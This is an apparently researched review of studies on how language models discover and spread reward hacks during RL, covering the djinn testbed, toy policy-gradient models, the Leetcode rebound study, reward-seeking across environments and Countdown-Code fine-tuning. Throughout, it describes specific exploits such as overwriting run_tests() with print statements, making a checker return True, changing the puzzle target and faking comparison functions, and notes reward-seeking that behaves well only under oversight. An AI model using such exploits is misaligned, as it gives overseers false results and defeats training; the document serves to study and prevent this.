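In its first study with its djinn testbed, EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking and mostly failed. The study used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular string as a comment. Others are difficult for open models, such as changing the test inputs before the grader uses them to compute the expected answers. Each problem contains a hint disguised as a specification, a log or an error message. A model could in principle work out the exploit from the prompt, but it would first have to notice and interpret the hint.

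EleutherAI ran RL mainly on the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, partly because Llama models were much worse at finding exploits even when told to look. It tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, and different exploit mixtures and training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

The team measured hacking by the gap between the flawed graders' rewards and the secure grader's rewards. In an example run, this gap grew five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even this gap overstated the hacking, because many of the "hacks" were genuine but buggy attempts that passed because the flawed grader had too few tests.

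The researchers then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35% of them. When the prompt did not ask, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. By this measure, the two models were equally able to find exploits, but GPT-OSS 20B was much more likely to use them without being asked.

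A smaller model, Qwen 3 4B, was not capable enough to find many of the exploits. It scored high on the exploit of passing an inadequate test suite because its honest solutions often mishandled edge cases. Fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. One exception was replacing the grader's comparison functions with fake ones, which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B managed only after fine-tuning.

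EleutherAI speculates that Qwen learns slowly under RL because its tendency changes slowly. That is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. The RL runs used different sizes of Qwen from the fine-tuning experiment and did not include a matching run with GPT-OSS.

The explanation also has to fit the Leetcode experiments, where Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the tests in every run within about 100 steps. This could be because one exploit works on every problem in the Leetcode environment, so the model can reuse what it learns from each success. In djinn, each grader accepts only its own kind of exploit, so a model that has learned to insert a magic string gains nothing on most other problems unless it generalises from that trick to looking for flaws. Qwen 3 32B showed little of this kind of generalisation after fine-tuning.

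GPT-OSS doesn't always hack more readily, though. Golechha and colleagues trained two GPT-OSS models and two Olmo 3 models on the synthetic documents, then put them through RL without hints in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt also described the hacks, all four learned. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full post-training, while the Olmo models had had none. But GPT-OSS 120B reliably learned to hack when Yudelson and Ivanov trained it on a varied set of flawed coding environments in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Whether a model family hacks readily seems to depend on its earlier training and on the exploits available, so a ranking from one testbed may not hold in another.

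### Estimating the rate of a rare exploit

If an exploit appears once in a million responses, measuring its rate by ordinary sampling takes several million responses. A later EleutherAI study tried to estimate such rates with fewer samples. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of some exploits and measured how often saved copies of the model used other kinds. The training was supervised, with no reward to reinforce exploits, so the results concern how a tendency to exploit grows and how to measure it, not how a model discovers a hack during reinforcement learning.

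The study used importance sampling, which means sampling from a distribution where the rare event is common and then correcting for the difference. It assumes that a reasoning model usually thinks about an exploit before writing it. The procedure is:

1. Fine-tune another copy of GPT-OSS 20B on problems paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between. This copy is the donor.
2. Let the donor reason about each problem before answering. It still produced working exploits about 34% of the time, and its reasoning usually showed that it intended to.
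3. Take the first few words of the donor's reasoning, insert them at the start of the reasoning of the model under study, and let that model finish the response.
4. Record E = 1 if the response is a successful exploit and E = 0 if not.
5. Multiply E by p(y) / q(y), where y is the opening, p(y) is the probability that the model under study would have written it unaided, and q(y) is the probability that the donor would.
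6. Average the results over all the samples.

For a single problem with m samples, the estimate is

(1 / m) × Σ E_i × p(y_i) / q(y_i)

Suppose the donor begins 1 in 10 responses with "The grader only checks", and the model under study begins 1 in 100,000 that way. Each exploit that follows this opening then gets a weight of 0.0001. If half of the completions after the opening are exploits, the opening adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.000005 to the estimate. The weight corrects for how much more often the donor uses the opening, so this equals the true rate at which the model under study would reach an exploit this way, 0.00001 × 0.5.

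EleutherAI compared the estimates with rates measured by ordinary sampling, using 64 responses per problem at the earlier checkpoints and 3 at the later ones:

| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Estimated exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 44% | 110% |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000. The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is uncertain because it rests on about two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty can't explain a 100,000-fold difference. The last estimate is above 100%, which is impossible for a probability and shows how noisy the method is.

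The formula is correct on average as long as the donor could produce every opening that the model under study could. In practice, it goes wrong when the donor almost never produces the openings that lead to most of the exploits. Suppose the model under study nearly always starts with ordinary reasoning and then exploits the grader once in 2,000 responses. One time in a million, it starts by planning an exploit, and half of those plans succeed. Its true exploit rate is about 0.05%, and almost all of those exploits come from responses that start with ordinary reasoning.

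Suppose the donor starts with ordinary reasoning in only one of every 10,000 responses. A sample of 100 donor openings will probably contain only plans to exploit, and the estimate will be about 0.00005%, a thousand times too low. Very occasionally, a sample will include an ordinary opening that leads to an exploit and receives a very large weight. These rare cases make the estimate correct on average, but a researcher who runs the procedure once will almost certainly miss them.

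EleutherAI concluded that something like this had happened, because most early exploits did not begin with a plan. The estimates were more accurate for four kinds of exploit that were more complicated and did not appear in ordinary sampling until checkpoint 25. At that checkpoint, the estimated rate was 0.081% and the measured rate was 0.099%. This could mean the method suits exploits that require planning, but the estimates for other exploits were also converging by then.

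The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the 6 cases in which a kind of exploit later passed a 10% rate from the 10 in which it did not. But 8 of those 10 came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the test was easy. A developer cannot yet use a low estimate to show that an RL run is safe.

### Accidental and deliberate discovery

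A discovery is accidental if the model writes an exploit without seeing it as a way around the grader, and deliberate if the model reasons its way to it. To tell them apart, EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass":

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no exploit-related words | Median position of the first such word |
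|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74.0% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41.0% |

The first row is only three out of four exploits, but the change between the other two rows is large. Over the same period, the overall exploit rate rose from 0.45% to 6.6%. If the examined exploits are representative, those with exploit-related words became about 33 times as common, and those without became about four times as common. Most of the growth was therefore in exploits that looked deliberate, although accidental ones increased too.

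A word search is a crude test of intention, because a model can plan to fool a grader without using any of these words or writing the plan down. EleutherAI classifies eight of the ten kinds of exploit it tested as requiring deliberate reasoning. It considers only the other two, hardcoding and exhausting the grader's resources, likely to result from poor code. The only two exploits it saw at checkpoint 1 were of kinds it classifies as deliberate. One kind uses a function that accepts an extra argument containing the answer, and the other adds a string that switches off the tests. The disguised hints may explain this, since a model could mistake a hint for a genuine specification and trigger the exploit without intending to cheat.

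Beigi and colleagues found a similar shift during actual RL. Between steps 40 and 200, the share of hacks in the fixed collection that their model defended as correct solutions fell from 82% to 14%, while the share it acknowledged as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. Because the hacks were the same each time, these figures measure how the model's judgment of hacks changed, not how it found its first exploit.

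The shift may also be happening across generations of AI systems. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier systems usually found hacks by randomly exploring different behaviours, whereas recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and then hack on purpose. This affects the waiting-time calculation because, when discovery is accidental, each exploit has its own rate, which depends on how often the model's ordinary habits produce it. A model that deliberately looks for flaws can find exploits it would almost never have written by habit, and learning to look makes many of them more likely at once.

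A model may hack deliberately without thinking about reward, simply to make the tests pass. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines reward-seeking as reasoning about what would lead to high reward and acting accordingly, which can happen with or without reward hacking. For example, a reward-seeking model might consider hardcoding the tests but decide against it because another grader would probably catch it. Meinke argues that reward-seeking models behave well under oversight but misbehave once they expect graders to be absent or flawed.

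The Anthropic documents produced a mild form of this combination. In the largest model, the documents about a Claude that never hacks reduced hacking from 4.7% to 3.5% but raised reward-seeking reasoning from 0.5% to 2.2%. The researchers attribute the increase to the fact that some of the documents described following the user's intent as the best way to earn reward. A model with a low baseline rate of hacking can therefore still think about its grader quite often. RL on flawed environments can increase both hacking and thinking about the grader. Yudelson and Ivanov found that after such training, GPT-OSS 120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and sought reward more often than before.

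### The boat that circled for points

A well-known case of reward hacking involves no knowledge of cheating. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

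The boat agent had no pretraining on human play or text from which it could have learned this strategy. OpenAI mentions learning from human demonstrations and from similar games only as possible ways to prevent such behaviour. Meinke uses the agent as an example of reward hacking without reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward.

Knowledge, ability and tendency don't explain the boat's exploit well. The agent had no information about the flaw, and before training it couldn't steer a well-timed circle. But an untrained agent that presses the controls more or less at random will sometimes hit a target and earn points. Training can then build the full exploit from small rewarded steps, so the first rollout doesn't need to contain the whole circle. Random exploration is enough to find an exploit when there are only a few possible actions and partial success earns some reward.

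A language model with no pretraining would be very unlikely to find an exploit through random exploration. Suppose `sys.exit(0)` takes four tokens and the model picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 150,000. The chance of producing those four tokens in order is about one in 5 × 10^20, and the program around them would also have to run. Even in EleutherAI's study, the model that produced exploits by accident could already write working code. Pretraining made those exploits possible, although it had not taught the model to see them as hacks.

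For the boat, "prior" can therefore mean only a starting distribution. An untrained network assigns a probability to every action, but none of those probabilities come from experience. When someone attributes a hack to a model's prior, they may mean that the model had learned to cheat, that it had learned a harmless habit that happens to exploit the grader, or only that the exploit was likely enough to turn up in sampling.

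## How an exploit spreads after its first reward

Once an exploit earns a reward, it competes with everything else the policy does on the same prompts. It may become the dominant behavior within a few dozen training steps, or stay rare for the rest of the run while the model gets better at honest solutions. In July 2026, the research group Geodesic published a toy model of this competition small enough to work through by hand.

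### Honest work, hacking and failure

The toy policy has three behaviours, each with its own logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training follows the gradient of the average reward, which pushes the logit of behaviour i by

π_i × (r_i − r̄)

Here π_i is the behaviour's current probability, r_i is its reward, and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. Training therefore reinforces a behaviour strongly only when the policy produces it often and it scores well above average.

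Geodesic gives honest work a reward of 0.8, for a model that can solve 80% of the tasks properly. Hacking always works, so it earns 1.0, and failure earns 0. The table shows the push at two points that a training run might pass through:

| Behaviour | Probability | Reward minus average | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Early: average reward 0.242* | | | |
| Failure | 70% | −0.242 | −0.169 |
| Honest work | 29% | +0.558 | +0.162 |
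| Hacking | 1% | +0.758 | +0.008 |
| *Late: average reward 0.802* | | | |
| Honest work | 99% | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Hacking | 1% | +0.198 | +0.002 |

At the early point, hacking earns the higher reward, but training pushes the policy towards honest work about 21 times as strongly as towards hacking, because the policy produces honest work 29 times as often. Both behaviours become more common as failures become rarer, but honest work increases far more.

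At the late point, no responses fail, so the average reward depends mostly on honest work. Honest work's reward of 0.8 is slightly below that average because hacking earns more, so the update makes honest work less likely and hacking more likely. With hacking at 1% of responses, the update begins to push hacking up more strongly than honest work when failures fall to about 0.5%.

So in this model the prior shapes what the policy learns first, but the flaw determines where it ends up after long training. Geodesic notes that the full-gradient version always converges on the highest-reward behaviour eventually. To show this, it suggests starting the simulation with hacking suppressed, letting the policy settle on honest work, and then adding update steps until the policy shifts towards hacking.

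"Eventually" can be a very long time. When only honest work and hacking remain and hacking is still rare, the update rule implies that hacking needs roughly

1 / (2 × d × p)

units of training to take over, where d is the difference between the two rewards and p is hacking's probability at that point. With d = 0.2 and p = 1%, that is about 250 units. With p = 0.1% it is about 2,500. Rare behaviours spread this slowly because a small p counts twice. It weakens the push on the logit, and a given change in the logit also moves a small probability less. In the Price equation that Soubki and colleagues derived, this means that the reweighting of a rare exploit is itself close to 1.

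Halving the reward difference gives a developer as much extra time as halving the exploit's probability. If the difference is zero, the exploit has no reward advantage and the formula no longer applies.

Real training differs from these figures in two ways, which have opposite effects on how fast hacking spreads. Geodesic's update omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which matters most in the late stage. With the division, a single hack that earns 1.0 among fifteen honest answers at 0.8 still gets the full advantage of 3.87, so GRPO should reach the hacking stage sooner. But the 0.8 is an average over tasks, and a hack scores no higher than an honest answer on tasks the model reliably solves.

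### Why identical runs can end differently

The gradient in the toy model uses exact probabilities, but a real training step uses a handful of rollouts. The sampled gradient replaces a behaviour's probability with the share of rollouts that show it. For a rare behaviour, that share can be far from the true probability.

At the early point in the table, about 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no hack. A typical group might have six failures and two honest successes, which gives honest work a push of 0.15 and hacking no push. Another group might have five failures, two honest successes and one hack. Honest work then gets a push of 0.12 and hacking gets 0.084, about 11 times what the exact calculation gives hacking. The sampled pushes average out to roughly the calculated values over many groups, but a run that draws the second kind of group early will produce more hacks at the next step,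 so it is more likely to reinforce hacking again.

Geodesic simulated this with two equally rewarded behaviours and one that earned less, and the first two started out equally likely. In the exact calculation, they stay equally likely. The sampled runs drifted towards one or the other, and they varied more with small batches and a high learning rate. When the two behaviours were honest work and hacking, some priors that led to honest work in the exact calculation sometimes led to hacking in the sampled runs after the same number of steps, so a prior that looks safe on average does not guarantee a safe run.

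Language models can diverge in this way too. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, 60 times with GRPO on questions that were mostly about the model itself. The runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. The trained models ended up very different. Some claimed to have feelings, one became a party loyalist, and another learned to announce that its draft deserved full marks. The design exaggerates the effect, because each update changed the grader as well as the policy, and half of the runs used a different wording for the rating request. Zhong describes it as a toy project.

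### Lock-in when two behaviours earn the same reward

If two behaviours a and b both earn the reward r, the gap between their logits changes at the rate

(π_a − π_b) × (r − r̄)

As long as the policy still fails sometimes, r is above the average, so whichever behaviour is more common gains on the other. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic and proves that the ratio between the two keeps growing in the exact version of the model. A behaviour that gets ahead early is then locked in, even if it is no better than the other. Which one gets ahead depends on the starting probabilities and chance, not on the grader.

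The same argument applies to the reasoning behind an answer if the grader scores only the answer. Geodesic's second model has three patterns of thought. One is ineffective, and the other two, "aligned" and "misaligned", succeed equally often in training but lead to different behavior elsewhere. Three simulated runs with different starting mixtures of these patterns had indistinguishable training curves, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern led to good behavior outside training.

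For a coding exploit, the two patterns might be overwriting the tests out of habit and overwriting them to fool the grader. Both earn the same reward, so whichever is more common at first has the advantage. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related argument that the reward function can only evaluate the motivations that the model's exploration reaches. Developers therefore have reason to care about how a model reasons before RL begins, even if its early scores look normal.

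Geodesic says these models are meant to build intuition and don't prove that language models behave the same way. The simulations cover only one task and three behaviours. Their exact dynamics also depend on a softmax with a separate logit for each behaviour, and language models don't have such logits. Geodesic says another kind of policy might depend even more on its starting point and settle permanently on a behaviour that isn't the best.

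### Failure, retreat and rebound

*When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, April 2026) found a pattern in real training runs that the toy model can partly explain. Wu and Tang used GRPO to train two small open models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard Leetcode problems. Each prompt contained the problem description and the first lines of the function to write. The rewards matched those in Wong and colleagues' Leetcode experiments, and the models could again overwrite `run_tests()`, though the prompts never suggested this.

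Training went through three phases, which appeared in both models with each of five random seeds:

- **Steps 0 to 10.** A large share of rollouts overwrote the tests from the very first step, but most of these attempts failed. The models wrote new tests with real `assert` statements, and their own solutions could not pass them.
- **Steps 10 to 25.** Overwriting became less common, and the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded, because the problems were too hard for them.
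- **From about step 25.** The models went back to overwriting the tests, but now replaced the checks with `print` statements that could not fail. Successful hacks soon dominated.

Qwen3-4B, by comparison, almost never tried to hack at the start. The first phase shows that even frequent attempts may matter little if they don't work. A baseline rate that counts every overwritten test would have suggested that Phi-4-mini would start hacking immediately, but the version of the exploit that eventually became dominant was different from the one it tried at first.

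The push formula reproduces this sequence when applied to the two kinds of overwriting separately. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of rollouts are honest attempts with an average reward of 0.1, 39% overwrite the tests with assertions and earn nothing, and 1% overwrite them with `print` statements and earn 1. The average reward is 0.07. Honest attempts get a push of +0.018, the failing overwrites −0.027 and the working ones +0.009. Overwriting as a whole declines because its most common form fails. Once the failing overwrites are gone and honest attempts make up 99% of rollouts, the average rises to 0.109. Honest attempts are then below average, and the working overwrites replace them.

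Wu and Tang suggest that practice at honest solving taught the models what an acceptable output looks like and so led them to the better hack. They did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the early rollouts included a few `print` overwrites, which reward would make more common even without honest practice.

They tested how the reward available from honest work affects whether hacking returns. In the first test, they switched to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to it. This agrees with the earlier finding that fewer Qwen3-4B runs hacked on easier problems. However, changing the problems also changes many other things, such as the length of the solutions and how often a clumsy overwrite would pass.

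In the second, cleaner test, the researchers limited the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update to 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. In both models, lower limits shortened the honest phase and made successful hacking start earlier. In the toy model's terms, the limit weakens the push towards honest work without changing the exploit, the flaw or the starting model. The exploit can therefore dominate sooner without being any more rewarding.

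By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the held-out Leetcode problems when it had access to the tests, and solved only 1.2% of them when it did not. Llama hacked 78.9% and solved 1.9%. The toy model offers an explanation for these low solve rates. When nearly every rollout hacks, the average reward is close to 1, above the 0.8 or 0.1 that honest attempts average. Training then discourages honest attempts except on the problems where they succeed, and even there it barely reinforces them, because the hacks pass too.

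Wu and Tang also tried to weaken the reinforcement of hacks. They used pairs of sentences unrelated to coding to extract a direction in the models' activations that corresponds to taking an illegitimate shortcut. Activity along this direction tracked the hacking rate more closely than activity along similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. They then reduced the reward for rollouts with high activity along the shortcut direction. With the better of two versions of this penalty, Phi-4-mini's hack rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems it could solve honestly rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Llama's hack rate fell from 78.9% to 15.1%.

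The rise in honest solutions supports the idea that hacking had crowded them out. However, the paper describes the penalty score inconsistently. In one place, the score comes from the model's state at the end of the prompt, which would be identical for every rollout in a group and so could not separate hacks from honest attempts. Elsewhere, each rollout has its own score, which is presumably what the code used.

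### A habit that works in many environments

Overwriting `run_tests()` with `print` statements works on every problem in that environment. Large RL runs combine many environments with different graders, and a trick that beats one grader may be useless against the others, as in EleutherAI's djinn testbed. But a model might learn to work out what each grader rewards. This habit of reward-seeking could help in many environments, including some with flaws the model hasn't seen before.

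*Physics of RL*, a blog post about when such a habit should emerge, sorts the rollouts in each environment into those that reason about reward and those that don't. The average reward is

p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, s is the average reward with it, and l is the average reward without it. The post calls l the local skill, because it comes from rules of thumb that help in one environment and may not help in others. The push on the habit is then

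p × (1 − p) × (s − l)

If reasoning about reward helps, s − l is positive and the habit grows. But both skills can improve with practice, each in proportion to how often the policy uses it. When reward-seeking is rare, almost all practice goes to the local skill. In a single environment, the local skill may catch up before the habit has spread, after which reasoning about reward no longer helps. The habit can still spread if its initial advantage is large enough and the local skill improves slowly, or if the reward-seeking skill improves fast enough to overtake the local one.

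Adding environments can let reward-seeking become common before local skills catch up. Suppose a local skill catches up after 10 units of training, reward-seeking has a lead of 0.5 until then, and p starts at 0.1%. By the same reasoning as for the rare hack, reward-seeking needs about 1 / (0.5 × 0.001) = 2,000 units to become common in one environment, so the local skill catches up first. Now suppose the model trains on N environments in parallel, and that any strengthening of reward-seeking in one carries over fully to all the others, while local skills do not carry over at all. Reward-seeking then grows N times as fast, but each local skill still takes 10 units to catch up. With about 200 environments, reward-seeking becomes common first. If p starts at 0.01%, this takes about 2,000 environments.

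This simplified version explains the main result of *Physics of RL*, which defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. Plotting critical diversity against the starting probability on logarithmic scales gives a roughly straight line, so a habit that is very rare in the starting model can still take over if the training is varied enough. Similar lines appeared in simulations where environments differed from each other and similar ones shared more of what the model learned. The slopes of these lines are more informative than the actual numbers of environments, because the simulations were rescaled to keep those numbers manageable.

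Adding environments in the example also adds training, but the result doesn't depend on the extra training. If total training stayed fixed, each local skill would get only 1/N of the practice and take N times as long to catch up. The habit would still gain from all the environments, so the critical number would be the same, provided the run was long enough for the habit to spread at all.

A model could learn to think about what the tests probably check even when the grader is sound. Such thinking can help it write a better honest solution, and the reward reinforces the thinking along with the solution. The model could then use this habit to find a flaw in the first unsound environment it encounters. Hacking would still require a flaw, but finding the exploit would no longer depend on a lucky rollout.

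### Where the scaling argument could fail

The result depends on reward-seeking carrying over between environments better than local skills do, which *Physics of RL* assumes. The post also treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, sorts every rollout into one of two classes, and assumes that reward-seeking and local skills don't improve each other. A reader points out in a comment that the post's model ignores the resources that skills use. If reasoning about reward is useful only to an AI that already has the local skill, training might do better to develop that skill further and skip the extra reasoning. The post suggests a refinement that would instead make reasoning about reward easier to learn, by letting local skills also help rollouts that use it.

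Even if varied training favours a general habit, that habit need not be reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally. In that case the earlier lock-in result applies, because the reward cannot separate equally successful motivations and the model's prior again influences which one it learns. According to another comment on *Physics of RL*, arithmetic also helps in many environments and is not a form of reward-seeking.

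The framework also suggests ways to intervene before RL. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, considers filtering the training data to remove information about how AI companies train models. A model that lacks details of a specific environment is less likely to recognise it as a place to look for score, which lowers p, and less able to game it, which lowers s. Puria is more wary of removing general knowledge about graders. A model that strongly associates literal-minded compliance with automated graders may not carry that behaviour into its work with people. If it knew less about graders, the same behaviour might become part of a broader habit.

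### Tests on language models

*Physics of RL* recommends testing the idea on small language models, where researchers can set or measure each quantity. They would first fine-tune a model to reason about reward at a known rate. They would then train it on single environments to see whether a larger lead makes this habit spread faster, and on several together to see whether the habit can spread from a lower starting rate.

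*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) examines why some traits become more common during RL and which training pressures are responsible. It presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures those pressures so that researchers can compare and test explanations they have mostly argued about in words. Unlike the toy models, the framework has been verified on real language models in several RL pipelines. Like the scaling argument, it predicts that more varied training with the same compute favours strategies that work across environments. Knowing which pressure is at work would also help researchers choose a remedy, since a habit that grows because it transfers well needs a different response from one that grows because it was common to begin with.

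Meinke, a co-author of that work, believes that current models are already generally reward-seeking, and cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded that particular action, so the models must have arrived at it by pursuing a high score. If so, a general habit can produce exploits that never appeared in training. But we can't be certain of the models' motive from their actions alone, and one incident cannot show how varied the training had to be to produce such a habit.

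Evidence from open models gives less support to the idea that RL reliably produces the habit. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different points in its RL training and used synthetic documents to teach them that the grader would reward one thing while users or developers wanted another. The later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have started with too weak a tendency to reason about reward, or its training may have been too uniform. The scaling argument allows for either explanation, but it would also have allowed for the opposite result, so the replication is not strong evidence for or against the argument until someone measures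 the starting rate, the lead and the transfer in the same model.

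## Experiments that change the model and keep the flaw

If a model's prior matters as much as the toy models suggest, different starting models should behave differently in the same flawed environment. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with Countdown-Code, an environment where a model can edit both an arithmetic puzzle and the function that checks the answer. They trained eight models in it directly, then repeated the training on models they had first fine-tuned on data containing a few hacks.

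### One puzzle, two scores

Each puzzle has a few numbers and a target. The model must write an expression that uses every number exactly once and equals the target. For example, if the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target is 57, a correct answer is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. The model writes its expression in an empty slot in the puzzle file and returns both files in full.

The training reward depends on whether the returned solution passes the returned test, and correct formatting earns an additional reward. A second score, not used in training, exposes any hack by checking the expression against the original numbers and target.

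Of the eight models trained directly, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic. All eight could see and rewrite the checking function, so the six had the same information about the flaw as the two that hacked.

It isn't clear why these two models hacked and the others didn't. Extra training on code doesn't explain both cases. The coding version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 hacked and the general version did not, but among the 3-billion-parameter models, the general version hacked.

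### About 190 hacks in 15,599 examples

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the models on their filtered set of 15,599 o4-mini answers, of which 1.2%, or about 190, were hacks. o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, for example by making the checking function return True. After five passes through this set, the models were trained with the same RL as before.

The fine-tuned models still rarely hacked at the start of RL, but several that had previously resisted hacking learned to do it within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached peak hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely next token and 85.0% when it sampled at temperature 1. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

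Fine-tuning on o4-mini's answers also teaches a model the output format and a style of reasoning, and either could have affected the RL run. To check, the researchers removed the hacks from the data and repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed near zero throughout RL, and the model's true score rose to about 78%. Both runs had the same flaw, original model and RL recipe, and shared nearly 99% of their fine-tuning data, so the hacks in the data account for the difference in hacking, at least for this model.

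How often a model would find the hack during training helps explain why so few were enough. If a fine-tuned model hacked in 1.2% of its rollouts, about 9% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one hack. If it also picked up o4-mini's habit of cheating when stuck, those hacks would mostly occur on puzzles that its other rollouts failed to solve, and GRPO reinforces a success most strongly when the rest of the group fails.

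The fine-tuning probably changed the models' tendency more than their knowledge or ability. The prompt already showed the checking function, and replacing its body with `return True` is easy for any model that can write Python.

Llama-3.1-8B's resistance is harder to explain. Khalifa and colleagues suggest only that its pretraining or post-training may have differed in some relevant way. Llama models don't seem to resist hacking in general. In the experiments with an incomplete test suite, Beigi and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 and OLMo all hacked 45% to 50% of the time by the end of training.

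### How concentrated the hacks have to be

The smaller models might have resisted because they saw too few hacks. Khalifa and colleagues tested this on three 3-billion-parameter models with fine-tuning sets of exactly 2,000 examples, in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. They swapped honest examples for hacks, so the amount of training stayed the same. These are the approximate hack rates the models reached under RL:

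| Model | 5% hacks in the data | 10% or 20% hacks in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking rose most slowly with 5% hacks. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of hacks affected only how soon hacking took over, but for the two Qwen models it also affected how common hacking became.

Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on about 190 hacks among 15,599 examples, but reached 80% after training on 100 hacks among 2,000. The proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number. However, the smaller set also contained far fewer honest solutions to learn from, and cheating can raise a model's reward more when the model is worse at the puzzles.

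The results for Qwen2.5-3B also suggest that honest examples matter. Without any fine-tuning, this model learned to hack about 60% of the time. After fine-tuning on data with 5% hacks, it reached only 19%. The honest 95% may have taught it to solve enough puzzles that hacking had less of an advantage. The experiment had no fine-tuning set with zero hacks for the small models, so it can't separate the effect of the honest examples from the effect of the hacks.

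*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) raises a related problem with any comparison of fine-tuning mixtures. Changing the mixture changes both how often the model hacks at the start and how its weights respond to later updates, so either could cause a difference in the outcome. In that paper's experiment, hacks made up 56% of accepted answers after one mixture and 61% after another, and RL raised both figures above 97%. Starting rates that high leave little room for the prior to matter. The Countdown-Code models started near zero, where a small difference can decide whether a run finds the exploit.

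### Rewriting the test or changing the question

Fine-tuning also seems to have affected which exploit the models learned. Khalifa and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B, which hacked only after fine-tuning, with Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through RL alone. When the models always output the most likely token, the 7B model's hacks all rewrote the test file, while the 3B model's hacks all changed the target number.

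Their answers to the puzzle with the target 57 show the difference. Neither model found the solution. The 7B model reasoned that it could override the test suite to guarantee a pass, then made the checking function return True and left the expression blank. The 3B model tried a few sums, concluded that the problem might contain an error, and gave 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, which equals 175, then changed the target to 175.

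o4-mini used the 7B model's exploit in the fine-tuning data, so the 7B model probably learned the method as well as the tendency to exploit. The 3B model's reasoning reads more like a confused attempt to finish the task than a plan to cheat. It found an exploit that fits small models' ordinary habit of adjusting the question when they can't get the right answer.

The two models also differ in size and training method, which weakens the comparison. The researchers updated all of the 3B model's weights but trained only a small set of added weights in the 7B model. A fairer test would compare the exploits of one model with and without the fine-tuning. That isn't possible with Qwen2.5-7B, because it never learned to hack without the fine-tuning.

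### Documents for and against hacking

Countdown-Code's fine-tuning data contained worked examples of cheating. Pretraining text more often discusses behaviour than demonstrates it, so training on documents that discuss behaviour comes closer to the conditions of pretraining. In 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic continued training pretrained models on documents about a Claude that always hacks and a Claude that never does.

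The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the documents from short lists of invented facts. One list contained the claims that Claude will never reward hack, that Anthropic's training environments are completely secure, and that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. The other contained the opposite claims and three more that linked maximising reward to hacking. The pro-hacking set was larger, at about 150 million tokens to the other's 92 million, but most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens, so the difference in size probably had little effect.

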